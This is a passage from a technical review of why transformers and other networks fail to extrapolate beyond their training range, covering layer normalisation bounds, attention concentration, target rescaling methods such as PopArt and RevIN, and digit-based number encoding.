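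Every non-constant polynomial eventually exceeds B, so no transformer of this kind can match one everywhere. This doesn't tell us where the failure starts, because B depends on the trained weights. The model trained on inputs and coefficients up to ±100 must have a B in the thousands, or it couldn't have fitted its training data. Under the theorem, a model trained on ±1 could stay accurate well beyond outputs of ±2, but the real models fail much sooner than the bound requires.

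### What gets past the other normalisation layers

Each of the 12 blocks in these transformers also normalises its inputs, once before attention and once before the feedforward network. These internal layers do not limit the output by themselves, because residual connections go around them. If X₀ is the encoded prompt and Φₗ is what block l adds, the vectors after the last block L are

X_L = X₀ + Φ₁(X₀) + Φ₂(X₁) + … + Φ_L(X_{L−1}).

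Normalisation bounds each Φₗ but not X₀. A linear encoding maps the query x to xW, where W is a fixed vector, so the vector at the query's position after the last block is xW plus a bounded term.

The same formula explains why the predictions settle at constants, which a maximum alone would not guarantee. As x grows, xW outweighs everything else in the sum, and the final normalisation removes its size and keeps only its direction. The normalised vector tends to

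β + γ · (W − m) / s for large positive x, and β − γ · (W − m) / s for large negative x,

where m and s are now the mean and spread of the entries of W. Neither expression contains anything from the prompt.

The example outputs in the prompt are at different positions from the query, so they can affect the query's vector only through attention. Attention averages vectors that have already gone through a normalisation layer, so the amount the example outputs add stays within fixed limits no matter how large those outputs are.

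Normalisation can make large values hard to distinguish. As a simplified case, suppose an output y enters as a vector of length |y|, at right angles to a position signal of length 1. After normalisation, the part that represents y is proportional to y/√(1 + y²). This ratio is 0.71 for y = 1, 0.995 for y = 10 and 0.999 for y = 20, so the model receives nearly the same input for 10 and 20.

Internal normalisation therefore limits the prediction when the coefficients grow and the query stays between −1 and 1, even without the final normalisation. Most of the experiments use this set-up.

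### Removing or enlarging the final normalisation

On straight lines, Naim and colleagues tried removing the final normalisation in two ways and enlarging its scale γ. The table gives the MSE at three coefficient scales.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,676 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 35.98 |
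| γ doubled after training | 0.73 | 1.50 | 17.18 |
| γ multiplied by 5 after training | 11.2 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| Trained with γ fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 38.68 |
| Trained from a large starting γ | 0.00003 | 0.93 | 37.79 |

Removing the layer from a trained model makes its predictions very inaccurate even at σ = 1, because the readout learned its weights on vectors of a particular size, so Naim and colleagues treat this result with caution. But the errors barely change between σ = 3 and σ = 10, where the model typically misses by about 40. If the vector at the query's position grew with the example outputs, the errors should grow too, so this fits the argument that internal normalisation limits the vector's growth.

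The model trained without final normalisation gives a fairer test. It was as accurate as the standard model inside the training range but did somewhat worse at σ = 10.

Multiplying γ by a factor after training seems to do little more than stretch every prediction. At σ = 1, the errors for factors of 1.5, 2 and 5 are 0.18, 0.73 and 11.2. These are close to 0.7 times (factor − 1)², as expected if each prediction's distance from a fixed centre were multiplied by that factor. Stretching helps on large functions, where the predictions were too small, but at σ = 1 the models with factors of 2 and 5 did worse than always answering zero, which gives an error of 0.44. The models trained with a larger γ could produce larger outputs but still failed. No training output went beyond ±2, so the extra range did not help reduce the training error.

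### A test for a hidden rule

The model might still compute the right answer internally and lose it only in the last step. In that case, removing the final normalisation should reveal a scale-equivariant rule like least squares. To check this, Naim and colleagues multiplied all example outputs in the prompt by a factor α and measured

r(α) = (average size of the new predictions) / (α · average size of the old predictions).

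Scale equivariance gives r(α) = 1 for every α. If r(10) is 0.5, predictions grew only fivefold when the outputs grew tenfold.

The ratio stayed close to 1 for least squares and kernel ridge regression. The transformer and the version trained without final normalisation both fell well below 1 as α grew. A predictor that is exact up to ±2 and cut off beyond that would score about 0.32 at α = 10. Because the ratio compares only average sizes, a score of 1 would not show that the predictions were right. A score far below 1 is still enough to show that the transformers were not doing least squares.

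So the final normalisation was not masking a correct rule. The test doesn't show what a transformer would learn without any normalisation, because the retrained model kept the normalisation layers inside its blocks. As α grows, these layers force r(α) towards zero whatever the model has learned.

A hand-built layer from the same paper shows what they prevent. It gives each example a weight in proportion to xᵢ · x, without the exponential that standard attention uses, and outputs

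prediction at x = (η/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where n is the number of examples and η is a step size. This is the prediction of linear regression after one step of gradient descent from zero. It is scale equivariant, but the construction works only without normalisation layers.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either. Naim and colleagues also trained a model with no attention and no normalisation. It encodes each example pair with a feedforward network, averages the results, and passes the average and the query to a second feedforward network. Its MSE was 0.00007 at σ = 1, 2.27 at σ = 3 and 41.92 at σ = 10, worse than the standard transformer at all three values. To fit a line, such a model has to learn products like xᵢyᵢ, and feedforward networks rarely compute products correctly outside their training range.

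### Attention that narrows to a few positions

Naim and colleagues put part of the remaining failure down to attention, the only means by which the examples can influence the prediction. Because of the exponentials in attention, a moderate difference in scores can become an extreme difference in weights. If the highest score exceeds every other score by at least Δ, and the query can attend to n positions, the top position receives a weight of at least

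1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−Δ)).

A prompt with 40 examples has n = 81 positions, one for each of the 40 inputs and 40 outputs and one for the query. The effective context size, 1 / Σⱼ aⱼ², measures how many positions the attention weights aⱼ are spread over. It equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if one position has all the weight.

| Score gap Δ | Smallest possible weight on the top position | Effective context size in that case |
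|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 81 |
| 2 | 8% | 57 |
| 5 | 65% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.0 |

Naim and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by measuring the first layer of the degree-1 model as they drew queries from wider and wider intervals. The gap between the two highest scores grew, and the effective context size fell to about 1.8 for queries between −9 and 9. Two positions with weights of two thirds and one third would give an effective size of 1.8. On average, each attention head used only about two of the numbers in the prompt, though all of them were still available.

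In this measurement, only the queries left the training range. The error tables come from an experiment where the coefficients grow and the queries stay between −1 and 1. The measurement therefore helps explain the boundary values but is only indirect evidence about the errors at large σ.

In a single attention layer without normalisation, the prompt can stop affecting the output. Naim and colleagues encode every number with the same linear map, so the score between the query x and a number t in the prompt is κ · x · t, where κ is fixed by the head's weights. The query's score with itself is κ · x². If x = 20 and the prompt contains 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5, the scores for the prompt numbers are 6κ, −16κ and 10κ, while the query's score with itself is 400κ.

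| κ | Score of 0.3 | Score of −0.8 | Score of 0.5 | Score of the query itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −16 | 10 | 400 |
| −1 | −6 | 16 | −10 | −400 |

With κ = 1 the query attends only to itself. With κ = −1 it attends only to −0.8, the smallest number in the prompt, whether that number is an input or an output. For large x the layer's output is x times a fixed vector that depends on the weights and the length of the prompt, plus terms that stay bounded. The examples affect only the bounded terms, so prompts of the same length from the lines 2x and −2x would produce the same growth.

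Naim and colleagues tested whether concentrated attention caused the failure. They first divided the attention scores of trained models by a constant T, which spreads the weights more evenly, and the errors rose. For straight lines, T = 2 raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.0002 and at σ = 10 from 27 to 30. With T at a million, attention is practically uniform, and the errors were 0.27 and 41. The results for degrees 2 to 6 were similar.

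A trained model can't adapt to flatter attention weights, so the experiments also included models trained from scratch with other attention rules. Sparsemax and entmax can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Linear attention leaves out the exponential, and CosFormer replaces it with a cosine-based weighting.

| Attention rule in training | MSE, σ = 1 | MSE, σ = 3 | MSE, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
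| Standard | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Standard, scores divided by a constant | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.41 |
| Linear | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.71 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 32.93 |
| Entmax | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 37.50 |

None of these models fixed the failure. Linear attention is the most informative case because it has no exponential to turn a gap in scores into near-total concentration of attention, yet its errors are close to the standard model's. Concentration may add to the errors on distant queries, but the failure on large coefficients doesn't depend on it. If these models kept the usual normalisation inside their blocks, they all limit how strongly large example outputs can affect the query.

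### The maximum as a safety property

A fixed maximum on predictions is a defect when the target grows without limit, but it is useful when an extreme prediction could do harm. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, give the example of a robot arm whose voltages come from a network that processes camera images. If the network's output has no limit, pixels brighter than any in training could lead to a dangerously high voltage.

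Their theory concerns feedforward networks of unlimited width. After training, the average prediction of such a network over random starting weights is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where y holds the n training outputs. The vector k(x) holds the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, xᵢ), a measure of similarity, between x and each training input. The matrix K holds the same quantity for each pair of training inputs.

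Ziomek and colleagues first prove that, without layer normalisation, some finite training set makes the average prediction grow without limit. With a single training example (x₁, y₁) where y₁ ≠ 0, the prediction is f(x) = y₁ · Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁), and for a ReLU network Θ(x, x₁) grows in proportion to x in the direction of x₁. The theorem covers activation functions for which multiplying the input by a positive λ multiplies the output by λᵏ, with k above ½. With L such layers, the growth is of order λ to the power kᴸ, which is linear for ReLU (k = 1) and an eighth power for three layers that square their inputs (k = 2). The theorem proves only that such training sets exist, so others may not cause unlimited growth.

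One layer normalisation anywhere in the network changes this, because Θ(x, x) then never exceeds some constant C. If the normalisation comes right after the first layer, the kernel depends on its two inputs only through

S(x, x′) = (x · x′/d + b²) / √((x · x/d + b²)(x′ · x′/d + b²)),

where d is the number of inputs and b is the scale of the random starting constants. With one input and b² = 0.01, the value Ziomek and colleagues used, the similarity between x and the training input 1 is 1 at x = 1, 0.997 at x = 5 and 0.995 in the limit. Inputs at x = 50 and x = 5,000 look practically identical to such a network, so its predictions level off.

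A limit on the prediction follows in two steps. We can write f(x) as the product of K^(−½)k(x) and K^(−½)y, so its size is at most the product of their lengths. The squared length of the first vector is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x), which can't exceed Θ(x, x) and is therefore at most C. The second is at most |y|/√λ long, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and |y| is at most √n times the largest training output in size. Together,

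|f(x)| ≤ √(C · n / λ) · max|yᵢ|.

The paper gives a different formula, n · √(C · max|yᵢ| / λ), which is wrong. Doubling all the outputs doubles f(x) but raises the paper's limit by only 41%. With a single training output of 100, and normalisation right after the first layer, C equals λ and the formula limits every prediction to 10, although the network predicts 100 at the training input. The proof uses √(n · max|yᵢ|) instead of √n · max|yᵢ| for the length of y, and 1/√λ instead of 1/λ for the largest factor by which K⁻¹ can stretch a vector. With these errors corrected, the prediction still has a finite limit.

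The limit can be very loose. For two training inputs whose kernel value is a fraction ρ of C, with ρ positive, it equals √(2/(1 − ρ)) times the largest output. At ρ = 0.99 it is about 14 times the largest output, and it grows as the inputs get closer together. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that the limit describes the worst case.

The guarantee of bounded outputs comes from combining normalisation with training. Ziomek and colleagues prove that, among all weights that fit the training data perfectly, some still give arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalisation. Their construction adds constants before the normalisation that are much larger than the number to be rescaled. In the simplest case, a number z enters as the vector (H, z, −z, −H) with H very large. Normalisation then divides by almost the same amount whatever z is, and the next layer can undo the division by multiplying.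 The result is z/√(1 + z²/H²). With H = 1,000, it is 9.9995 for z = 10 and 707 for z = 1,000, and it approaches 1,000 as z grows. Raising H makes this limit arbitrarily high.

Such weights also exist for a transformer with final normalisation, so it could follow a polynomial over a much wider range than its training data. Training did not push the models of Naim and colleagues towards these weights, because their loss on the training data was already close to zero.

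Ziomek and colleagues tested finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic. They compared a plain network with versions that normalise before every hidden layer, before only the first or before only the last. Beyond the data, the plain network continued in a straight line, while the normalised versions soon levelled off, and the position of the normalisation made little difference. Levelling off is the worse continuation for the straight line and the quadratic, so Ziomek and colleagues say that layer normalisation doesn't solve extrapolation and that continuing a trend is more appropriate for some data.

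Levelling off helped in a test where networks predicted, from nine chemical and physical features, how far the atoms in one protein structure deviate from those in another. The networks were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
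| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The plain network made more extreme predictions on large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. But a limited output can't fully explain the gain. XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, also makes constant predictions far outside the data, and it did worst of all. The value at which a model levels off evidently matters too.

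In a second test, networks estimated ages from photographs of faces. They trained on faces from four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and were tested on the fifth. R² on the unseen group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before every hidden layer, and both versions beat the plain network. The test ages were presumably in much the same range as the training ages, so this test covers unfamiliar images rather than larger outputs.

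## Rescaling targets and outputs to keep them in range

Before training, target normalisation rescales the values a network must predict, and it then undoes the rescaling on the network's predictions. This often makes training much easier, but whether it helps with extrapolation depends on how the scale is computed. If the scale is computed once from the training data, a test output ten times larger than any in training is still ten times larger after rescaling. Computing the scale afresh from each prompt can bring that output back into range.

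### Why large targets are hard to learn

Large targets distort the size of the training steps. The smallest two-layer network, f(x) = w · θ · x, shows this at x = 1. Suppose that it fits a target of 1 with w = 1 and θ = 1, and a target of 10 with w = 10 and θ = 1, and that the prediction is about 10% off in both cases. For the squared error ½(f − y)², the gradient for w is the error times θ, and the gradient for θ is the error times w. Going from the small target to the large one makes the gradient for w about ten times larger, in proportion to w itself. The gradient for θ becomes about a hundred times larger, although the correct value of θ is the same as before. Plain gradient descent on θ is stable only for learning rates below 2/w², so the limit falls from 2 to 0.02.

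The same thing happens in deep networks. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers, for no good reason. Many networks, including the transformers of Naim and colleagues, are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that removes most of this effect by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. But the output weights still have to grow in proportion to the targets, and each step moves a weight by only about the learning rate.

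Targets can also be too small. Bootleg, an image-recognition method from *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), trains a network to predict vectors of 384 numbers. Shrinking those vectors from a length of about 20 to 1 lowered the network's accuracy on one test from 65.4% to 57.6%. Multiplying the shrunken vectors by √384, which changes only their length, restored the accuracy to 65.4%.

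A different problem arises when the output unit levels off. Melodia (2018), in *Deep-Learning Estimation of Absorbed Dose for Nuclear Medicine Diagnostics*, gives the signal that the output unit passes back during training as

(a − t) · φ′(z),

where a is the output, t the target, and φ′(z) the slope of the activation function at the unit's input z. For a sigmoid the slope is a(1 − a). If the target is 5, the output can never exceed 1, and the signal fades as it gets closer to 1. It is −0.37 at a = 0.9, −0.04 at a = 0.99 and −0.004 at a = 0.999, although the error stays near 4 throughout.

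Under a squared-error loss, the largest targets dominate. If a network is 10% off on a target of 1 and on a target of 1,000, the squared errors are 0.01 and 10,000, so training mostly reduces the error on the larger target. The half-lives of atomic nuclei, an example from *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (Khakhar and Buckman, 2022), are an extreme case, ranging from about 10⁻²⁴ to 10³⁰ seconds. A network could predict zero for all the short-lived nuclei and barely increase its loss.

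Scale problems like these can look like a flaw in the architecture. *Matrix Zonotopic Attention* (2026) compared a new type of attention with standard ones on geometry tasks, such as finding the total length of the shortest network that connects a set of points. With raw targets in the tens of thousands, the standard models collapsed, some to an R² below zero. Normalising the targets largely prevented the collapse and left a smaller gap between the standard models and the new one, which the paper attributes to the architecture.

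### Standardising and min–max scaling

Standardising subtracts the mean μ of the training targets and divides by their standard deviation s:

z = (y − μ)/s, and afterwards ŷ = μ + s · ẑ,

where ẑ is the network's prediction in the new units. Min–max scaling maps the smallest training target to 0 and the largest to 1:

z = (y − min)/(max − min).

*Prescreening Point Defects in Semiconductors With Machine Learning* (2026) describes these as the two main techniques and scales both inputs and targets. The scaling constants have to be computed from the training data alone, or information about the test set leaks into training.

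Neither standardisation nor min–max scaling changes which outputs lie outside the training range. For straight lines with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of the outputs is 2/3, so standardised training outputs lie between −3 and 3. At σ = 10, the test outputs reach 30 in the same units. Min–max scaling makes this worse if the network ends in a sigmoid, a common choice for targets between 0 and 1, because the network then can't predict values above the largest training target. Min–max scaling is also sensitive to a single extreme value. If most targets lie between 0 and 10 and one is 1,000, it compresses the rest into the interval from 0 to 0.01.

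Standardising also can't make up for a network's lack of precision on small values. The transformer that Naim and colleagues trained on inputs and coefficients up to ±100 had a typical error of only 0.014 in standardised units at σ = 1, which would look very good in a training log. To get within 10% of the true values at σ = 1, it would have needed an error of 0.00002, about 700 times smaller.

Dividing by a very small scale is also risky. *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling* (2026), which trains networks to replace simulations of vibrating structures, describes this problem for outputs that are almost always zero. If such an output varies only through rounding errors of one part in a billion, standardising makes those errors as large as real signals, and part of the training goes into fitting noise.

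Standardising can raise the training error. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) proves, for an idealised network whose last hidden layer can take any values, that standardised targets give a lower training error than raw ones if the average variance of the raw targets is below 1. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one output and a penalty on large weights and hidden values. The penalty shrinks the predictions by an amount that doesn't depend on the scale of the targets, which leaves a squared error of c. With standardised targets, that error is c in the new units and c · s² in the original ones, where s² is the variance of the raw targets, so standardising lowers the error only if s² is below 1. The theorem concerns the error at the end of training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that large targets make that point harder to reach.

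### Logarithms and roots

Taking the logarithm of the target works well when relative errors matter. The network predicts z = ln y, and the final answer is e to the power of its prediction. An error of 0.1 in z multiplies the answer by e^0.1 = 1.105, or by 0.905 if the error is negative, so the answer is off by about 10% whether the true value is 3 or 3 million. This factor grows exponentially with the error in z, and an error of 2 makes the answer more than seven times too large.

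Logarithms only work for positive numbers, but polynomials take both signs. The function sign(y) · ln(1 + |y|) works for any real number, but it treats errors near zero as absolute rather than relative. *Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) predicts the gases in a planet's atmosphere from the light the planet reflects. Because some gases were completely absent on the early Earth, the paper raised each gas's abundance to its own exponent instead of taking logarithms. A root, for example, compresses large ranges and is defined at zero, since the fifth root of 10⁻¹⁰ is 0.01 and the fifth root of 0 is 0.

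Training on the logarithms of the targets also changes what the model learns to predict. If targets of 1 and 100 are equally likely, squared error on the raw values is lowest when the model predicts their mean, 50.5, while squared error on the logarithms is lowest when it predicts ln 10, which converts back to 10.

Taking logarithms, unlike standardising, changes how a network extrapolates. A ReLU network that predicts ln y from x extrapolates ln y as a straight line, so y is an exponential function of x. If the input is ln x instead of x, y follows a power of x. This can make extrapolation much better or much worse, as in the experiment of Aguilar and colleagues with x² and 4^(x−1), where the choice of coordinates determined the outcome.

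### PopArt

Standardising targets requires knowing them in advance, but in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the targets change as the program improves. Rewards also differ widely between tasks. In the Atari game Pong every point is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The DQN system limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, but as a result it learned to collect many rewards instead of a large total.

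Van Hasselt and colleagues update the scale during training instead. After each new target Y they compute

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY, ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², s² = ν − μ²,

where β is a small step size. This creates a new problem, because every change of μ and s changes the network's answers for all inputs, including those that were already right. The solution is to correct the last layer at the same moment. If the network computes f(x) = s(w · h(x) + b) + μ, where h(x) is the output of its last hidden layer, the correction is

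w_new = (s/s_new) · w, b_new = (s · b + μ − μ_new)/s_new.

Suppose s = 1, μ = 0, w · h(x) = 2 and b = 0.5, so the answer is 2.5. If s becomes 10 and μ becomes 5, the uncorrected answer would be 30. With the correction, w · h(x) becomes 0.2 and b becomes −0.45, so the answer is still 10 · (0.2 − 0.45) + 5 = 2.5. PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

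The method also limits how extreme a normalised target can be. After the update, Y differs from the new mean by (1 − β) times its distance D from the old one, and the new s² is at least β(1 − β)D². The normalised target is therefore never larger than √((1 − β)/β) in size, whatever the data. For β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100. If a target of a million arrives when the mean is 0 and the scale is 1, the scale jumps to about 10,000 and the normalised target is about 100. But a difference of 1 between ordinary targets then shrinks to about 0.0001 until the outlier's effect on the average fades.

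With PopArt, van Hasselt and colleagues could stop clipping rewards without losing overall performance on the Atari games. The method helps a network follow a range that changes during training. Once training stops, μ and s are fixed, so PopArt becomes ordinary standardisation, with all its limits outside the training range.

### Targets of very different sizes

A single scale can't suit all the targets if they differ by many orders of magnitude. Khakhar and Buckman built a task where half the inputs have targets around 1 and the other half have targets around 9 million. The standard deviation of all the targets is about 4.5 million, so standardising shrinks a difference of 1 between two small targets to about 0.0000002. The large targets still dominate the loss as much as before.

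The histogram loss, which Imani and White proposed in 2018, divides the range of outputs into k bins. The network predicts a probability for each bin, as a classifier does for each class. The loss is −ln of the probability that the network gave to the correct bin, so it doesn't depend on whether that bin stands for 1 or for 9 million. In three experiments, including one on Amazon reviews that mixed star ratings with character counts, networks trained with the histogram loss consistently learned the targets at every scale, while networks trained with absolute error or squared error (with or without standardising) did not.

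The bins set a hard limit on extrapolation because a value outside the range has no bin, and a bin that was never the right answer in training gets almost no probability. With a million bins and 4,096 units in the last hidden layer, the output weights alone also take up about 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Rescaling each series or prompt

The remedies so far use one scale for the whole training set. A forecasting model can instead compute a scale from the stretch of data in front of it. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, computes the mean m and variance s² of each input series and feeds the model

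z = γ · (x − m)/√(s² + ε) + β,

where γ, β and ε have the same roles as in layer normalisation. The model's forecast ẑ then becomes

ŷ = m + √(s² + ε) · (ẑ − β)/γ.

Unlike layer normalisation, RevIN keeps m and s and puts them back at the end.

The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the series 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and the series 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 are identical after this step. A model that has learned to continue the first one therefore extrapolates to the level and scale of the other two, giving 60 and 106 as their next values, even if it never saw numbers above 10 in training.

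Rescaling each series by its own mean and standard deviation fails when the level itself matters. If a water tank holds 100 litres, a series that ends at 50 and one of the same shape that ends at 100 need different forecasts, but the model receives the same inputs for both. Distant forecasts also fall outside the training range even after rescaling. If the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 continues, its value 100 steps later is 105, which is 72 standard deviations above the mean of the original five values.

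Naim and colleagues applied the same idea to polynomials. They divided the outputs in each prompt by the prompt's scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. On straight lines, this improved predictions far outside the training range but made them worse inside that range and just beyond it. At σ = 1, the MSE rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, which is more than a fifth of the average squared output.

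This pattern is expected. If the scale grows in proportion to the outputs, as a standard deviation or a maximum does, the network receives the same numbers at every σ. The combined method is then scale equivariant whatever the network has learned, so its MSE must be 0.10 · σ².

| σ | Standard transformer, measured MSE | Normalised prompts, calculated as 0.10 · σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.10 |
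| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 10 |

By this calculation, normalising reduces the error from about σ = 4 upwards, and at σ = 10 it lowers the NMSE from 0.65 to about 0.23. The error no longer rises suddenly, but it is mediocre everywhere. Naim and colleagues conclude that the size of the outputs contributes to the failure but can't explain all of it. They don't explain the loss of accuracy inside the training range. Least squares is both scale equivariant and exact, so a better training scheme might achieve both.

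Normalising the prompt helps only when the example outputs indicate how large the answer will be. If the examples come from x² with inputs between −1 and 1, no output exceeds 1, but the answer at x = 10 is 100. Dividing by the scale of the prompt still leaves the answer at least 100 times as large as the largest example output.

### Damped coefficients and Chebyshev polynomials

Researchers who work with polynomials can also keep the outputs small by choosing the polynomials differently. Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto (2024), in *DeepOSets*, trained a network without attention on polynomials of degree 1 to 10 (with no constant term). They drew the coefficient of xⁱ as

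cᵢ = dᵢ · e^(−i),

where dᵢ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The factor is 0.37 for x, 0.05 for x³ and 0.00005 for x¹⁰, and its purpose is to reduce excessive oscillation.

Since cᵢxⁱ = dᵢ(x/e)ⁱ, the damping is equivalent to dividing the input by e ≈ 2.72. At x = 2, the x¹⁰ term is typically about 0.05, instead of about 1,000 without damping. But the damping also removes most of the difficulty of a high degree. At x = 1, the x and x² terms account for 98% of the average squared output of a degree-10 polynomial, and at x = 2 they still account for 71%. Good results on such functions therefore show that a network can fit curves close to parabolas.

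On noisy examples from polynomials of degree 3 and 7, the network of Chiu and colleagues was more accurate than a least-squares fit that chose its degree by cross-validation. The network had learned from its training set that high-degree coefficients are tiny, but the least-squares fit was not given this information. A fit with a matching penalty on those coefficients would have come closer to the network's accuracy.

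Wilcoxson and colleagues took another route with their Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the rule

T₀ = 1, T₁ = x, Tₙ₊₁ = 2x · Tₙ − Tₙ₋₁,

and stay within ±1 on [−1, 1] because Tₙ(cos θ) = cos(nθ). Plain powers have the same bound, but Chebyshev polynomials swing between −1 and 1 across the whole interval, while x⁶ is almost flat in the middle. The average square of T₆ on the interval is 0.50, compared with 0.08 for x⁶. Written out,

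T₆ = 32x⁶ − 48x⁴ + 18x² − 1,

so a Chebyshev coefficient of 1 can correspond to ordinary coefficients of up to 48.

Damping therefore makes high-degree functions smoother, and a Chebyshev basis makes them wavier. Even at the same degree, results from the two set-ups aren't comparable with each other or with results for polynomials whose coefficients are all between −1 and 1. Neither protects against larger coefficients, because multiplying every coefficient by 10 still multiplies every output by 10. Outside [−1, 1], Chebyshev polynomials grow even faster than plain powers. At x = 2, for example, x⁶ is 64 and T₆ is 1,351.

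A network can also predict a function's coefficients instead of its values. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) replaced the last part of their model with a fixed polynomial formula, so that a transformer had to summarise examples of noisy cubic functions as a list of coefficients. They did this to see which function the model had inferred, and found that ordinary in-context training led to simpler functions than training the model to reproduce examples it had already seen. In principle, the network's output no longer has to grow with x, because the formula works for any x. But the effect of coefficient errors still grows with x. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x³ shifts the answer by at most 0.01 between −1 and 1, but by 10 at x = 10. If σ grows, the coefficients also leave the training range.

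### What rescaling can't repair

A model can get the scale of a function right and its shape wrong. Suppose that a method fits the best polynomial of degree at most two, and the examples come from x³ with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The constant and x² terms drop out by symmetry, and the best multiple of x is

(average of x⁴)/(average of x²) = (1/5)/(1/3) = 3/5.

The best linear fit to x³ is 3x/5. The average of x⁶ is 1/7, so the mean squared error (MSE) of this fit is 1/7 − (3/5)² · 1/3 = 4/175, or about 0.023. Dividing by the average squared target, 1/7, gives a normalised error (NMSE) of 0.16. For 10x³ the best fit is 6x, and the MSE grows to 2.3 but the NMSE is still 0.16. Any perfectly scale-equivariant method has the same NMSE at every target scale, so per-prompt normalisation can't lower the 16%.

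When a polynomial fit is one degree too low for its target, its relative error on [−1, 1] shrinks quickly as the target's degree rises. The best straight line leaves 44% of the mean square of x² unexplained, while the best polynomial of degree five leaves only 0.5% for x⁶. Outside that interval, the fit can be far off. The best straight line for x³ on [−1, 1] is 3x/5, which gives 1.2 at x = 2, where x³ is 8. Changing the units doesn't change the ratio between the fit and the target.

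A test of degree extrapolation should therefore report the NMSE at σ = 1 as well as at larger scales. Error at σ = 1 comes from the shape, and any additional error at larger σ comes from the scale.

### One value or a string of digits

How a network reads and writes numbers also determines which numbers are large for it. The polynomial transformers treat each number as a single value and multiply a learned vector by it. Golkar and colleagues applied this idea to text in 2023 with xVal, which replaces every number with the same special token and multiplies that token's vector by the number's value. To write a number, the model first predicts the special token, and a separate output then gives the value.

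xVal needs only one token per number, and nearby numbers have nearby vectors. But it inherits the range problem, because layer normalisation makes large values hard to tell apart. Golkar and colleagues therefore rescale the numbers in their data to lie between −5 and 5. A dataset with both half-lives of a second and half-lives of a billion years would squeeze the short ones into almost exactly zero.

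The alternative is to write numbers digit by digit. Khakhar and Buckman used this to make the histogram loss affordable. A number from 0 to 999,999 is one of a million bins, but it is also a string of six digits, each with ten possibilities. The network predicts one digit at a time, and the probability of the whole number is the product

p(a₁) · p(a₂ given a₁) · … · p(a₆ given a₁ to a₅).

The output layer needs ten units instead of a million. Khakhar and Buckman attribute the better accuracy on mixed scales to the histogram loss, and say that using digits makes this loss workable with millions of bins.

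| | One value per number | One token per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 123,456 | 1 | 6 |
| 1,999 and 2,000 as inputs | nearly the same | different in every digit |
| Loss | squared error, depends on the units | same size for every digit |
| Value ten times above the training range | a number outside the range | one more digit |

Writing outputs as digits keeps every token within a fixed set, but larger values can still be hard to produce. Suppose a network writes polynomial outputs in a fixed format such as 01.73, and all training outputs lie between −2 and 2. The tens digit is 0 in every training example, so a network that always writes 0 there makes no error on that digit in training. At σ = 10 it would have to write 17.35, whose tens digit is 1. Scientific notation, such as 1.735 × 10¹, keeps the string short but needs an exponent that never occurred in training.

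Written as digits, however, a value ten thousand times larger than any in training is only four digits longer. The network must still read and write those extra digits at positions that no training example filled.

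## Adding and multiplying longer numbers

Longer numbers use the same ten digits as shorter ones, but transformers have long had trouble adding longer numbers. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* trained three sizes of the language model T5, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights, on sums of up to 15 digits. All three scored zero on 20-digit sums.

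Training on longer sums helped some models more than others. After training on sums of up to 50 digits, the 220-million-parameter model got 86.2% of 60-digit sums right, the 770-million-parameter model 44.2% and the 3-billion-parameter model 98.8%. More examples of the same lengths did not help. After training on up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model got between 20% and 50% of 60-digit sums right, whether it had 100,000 training examples or 10 million.

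These models also had help with place value, because every digit came with a label, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". In one 60-digit answer, a model trained on 30 digits wrote the labels correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped ten digits, jumping to 10e27, and continued correctly to the end. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports no case in which a small transformer trained from scratch could add numbers longer than those it had trained on.

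### Finding the right digits

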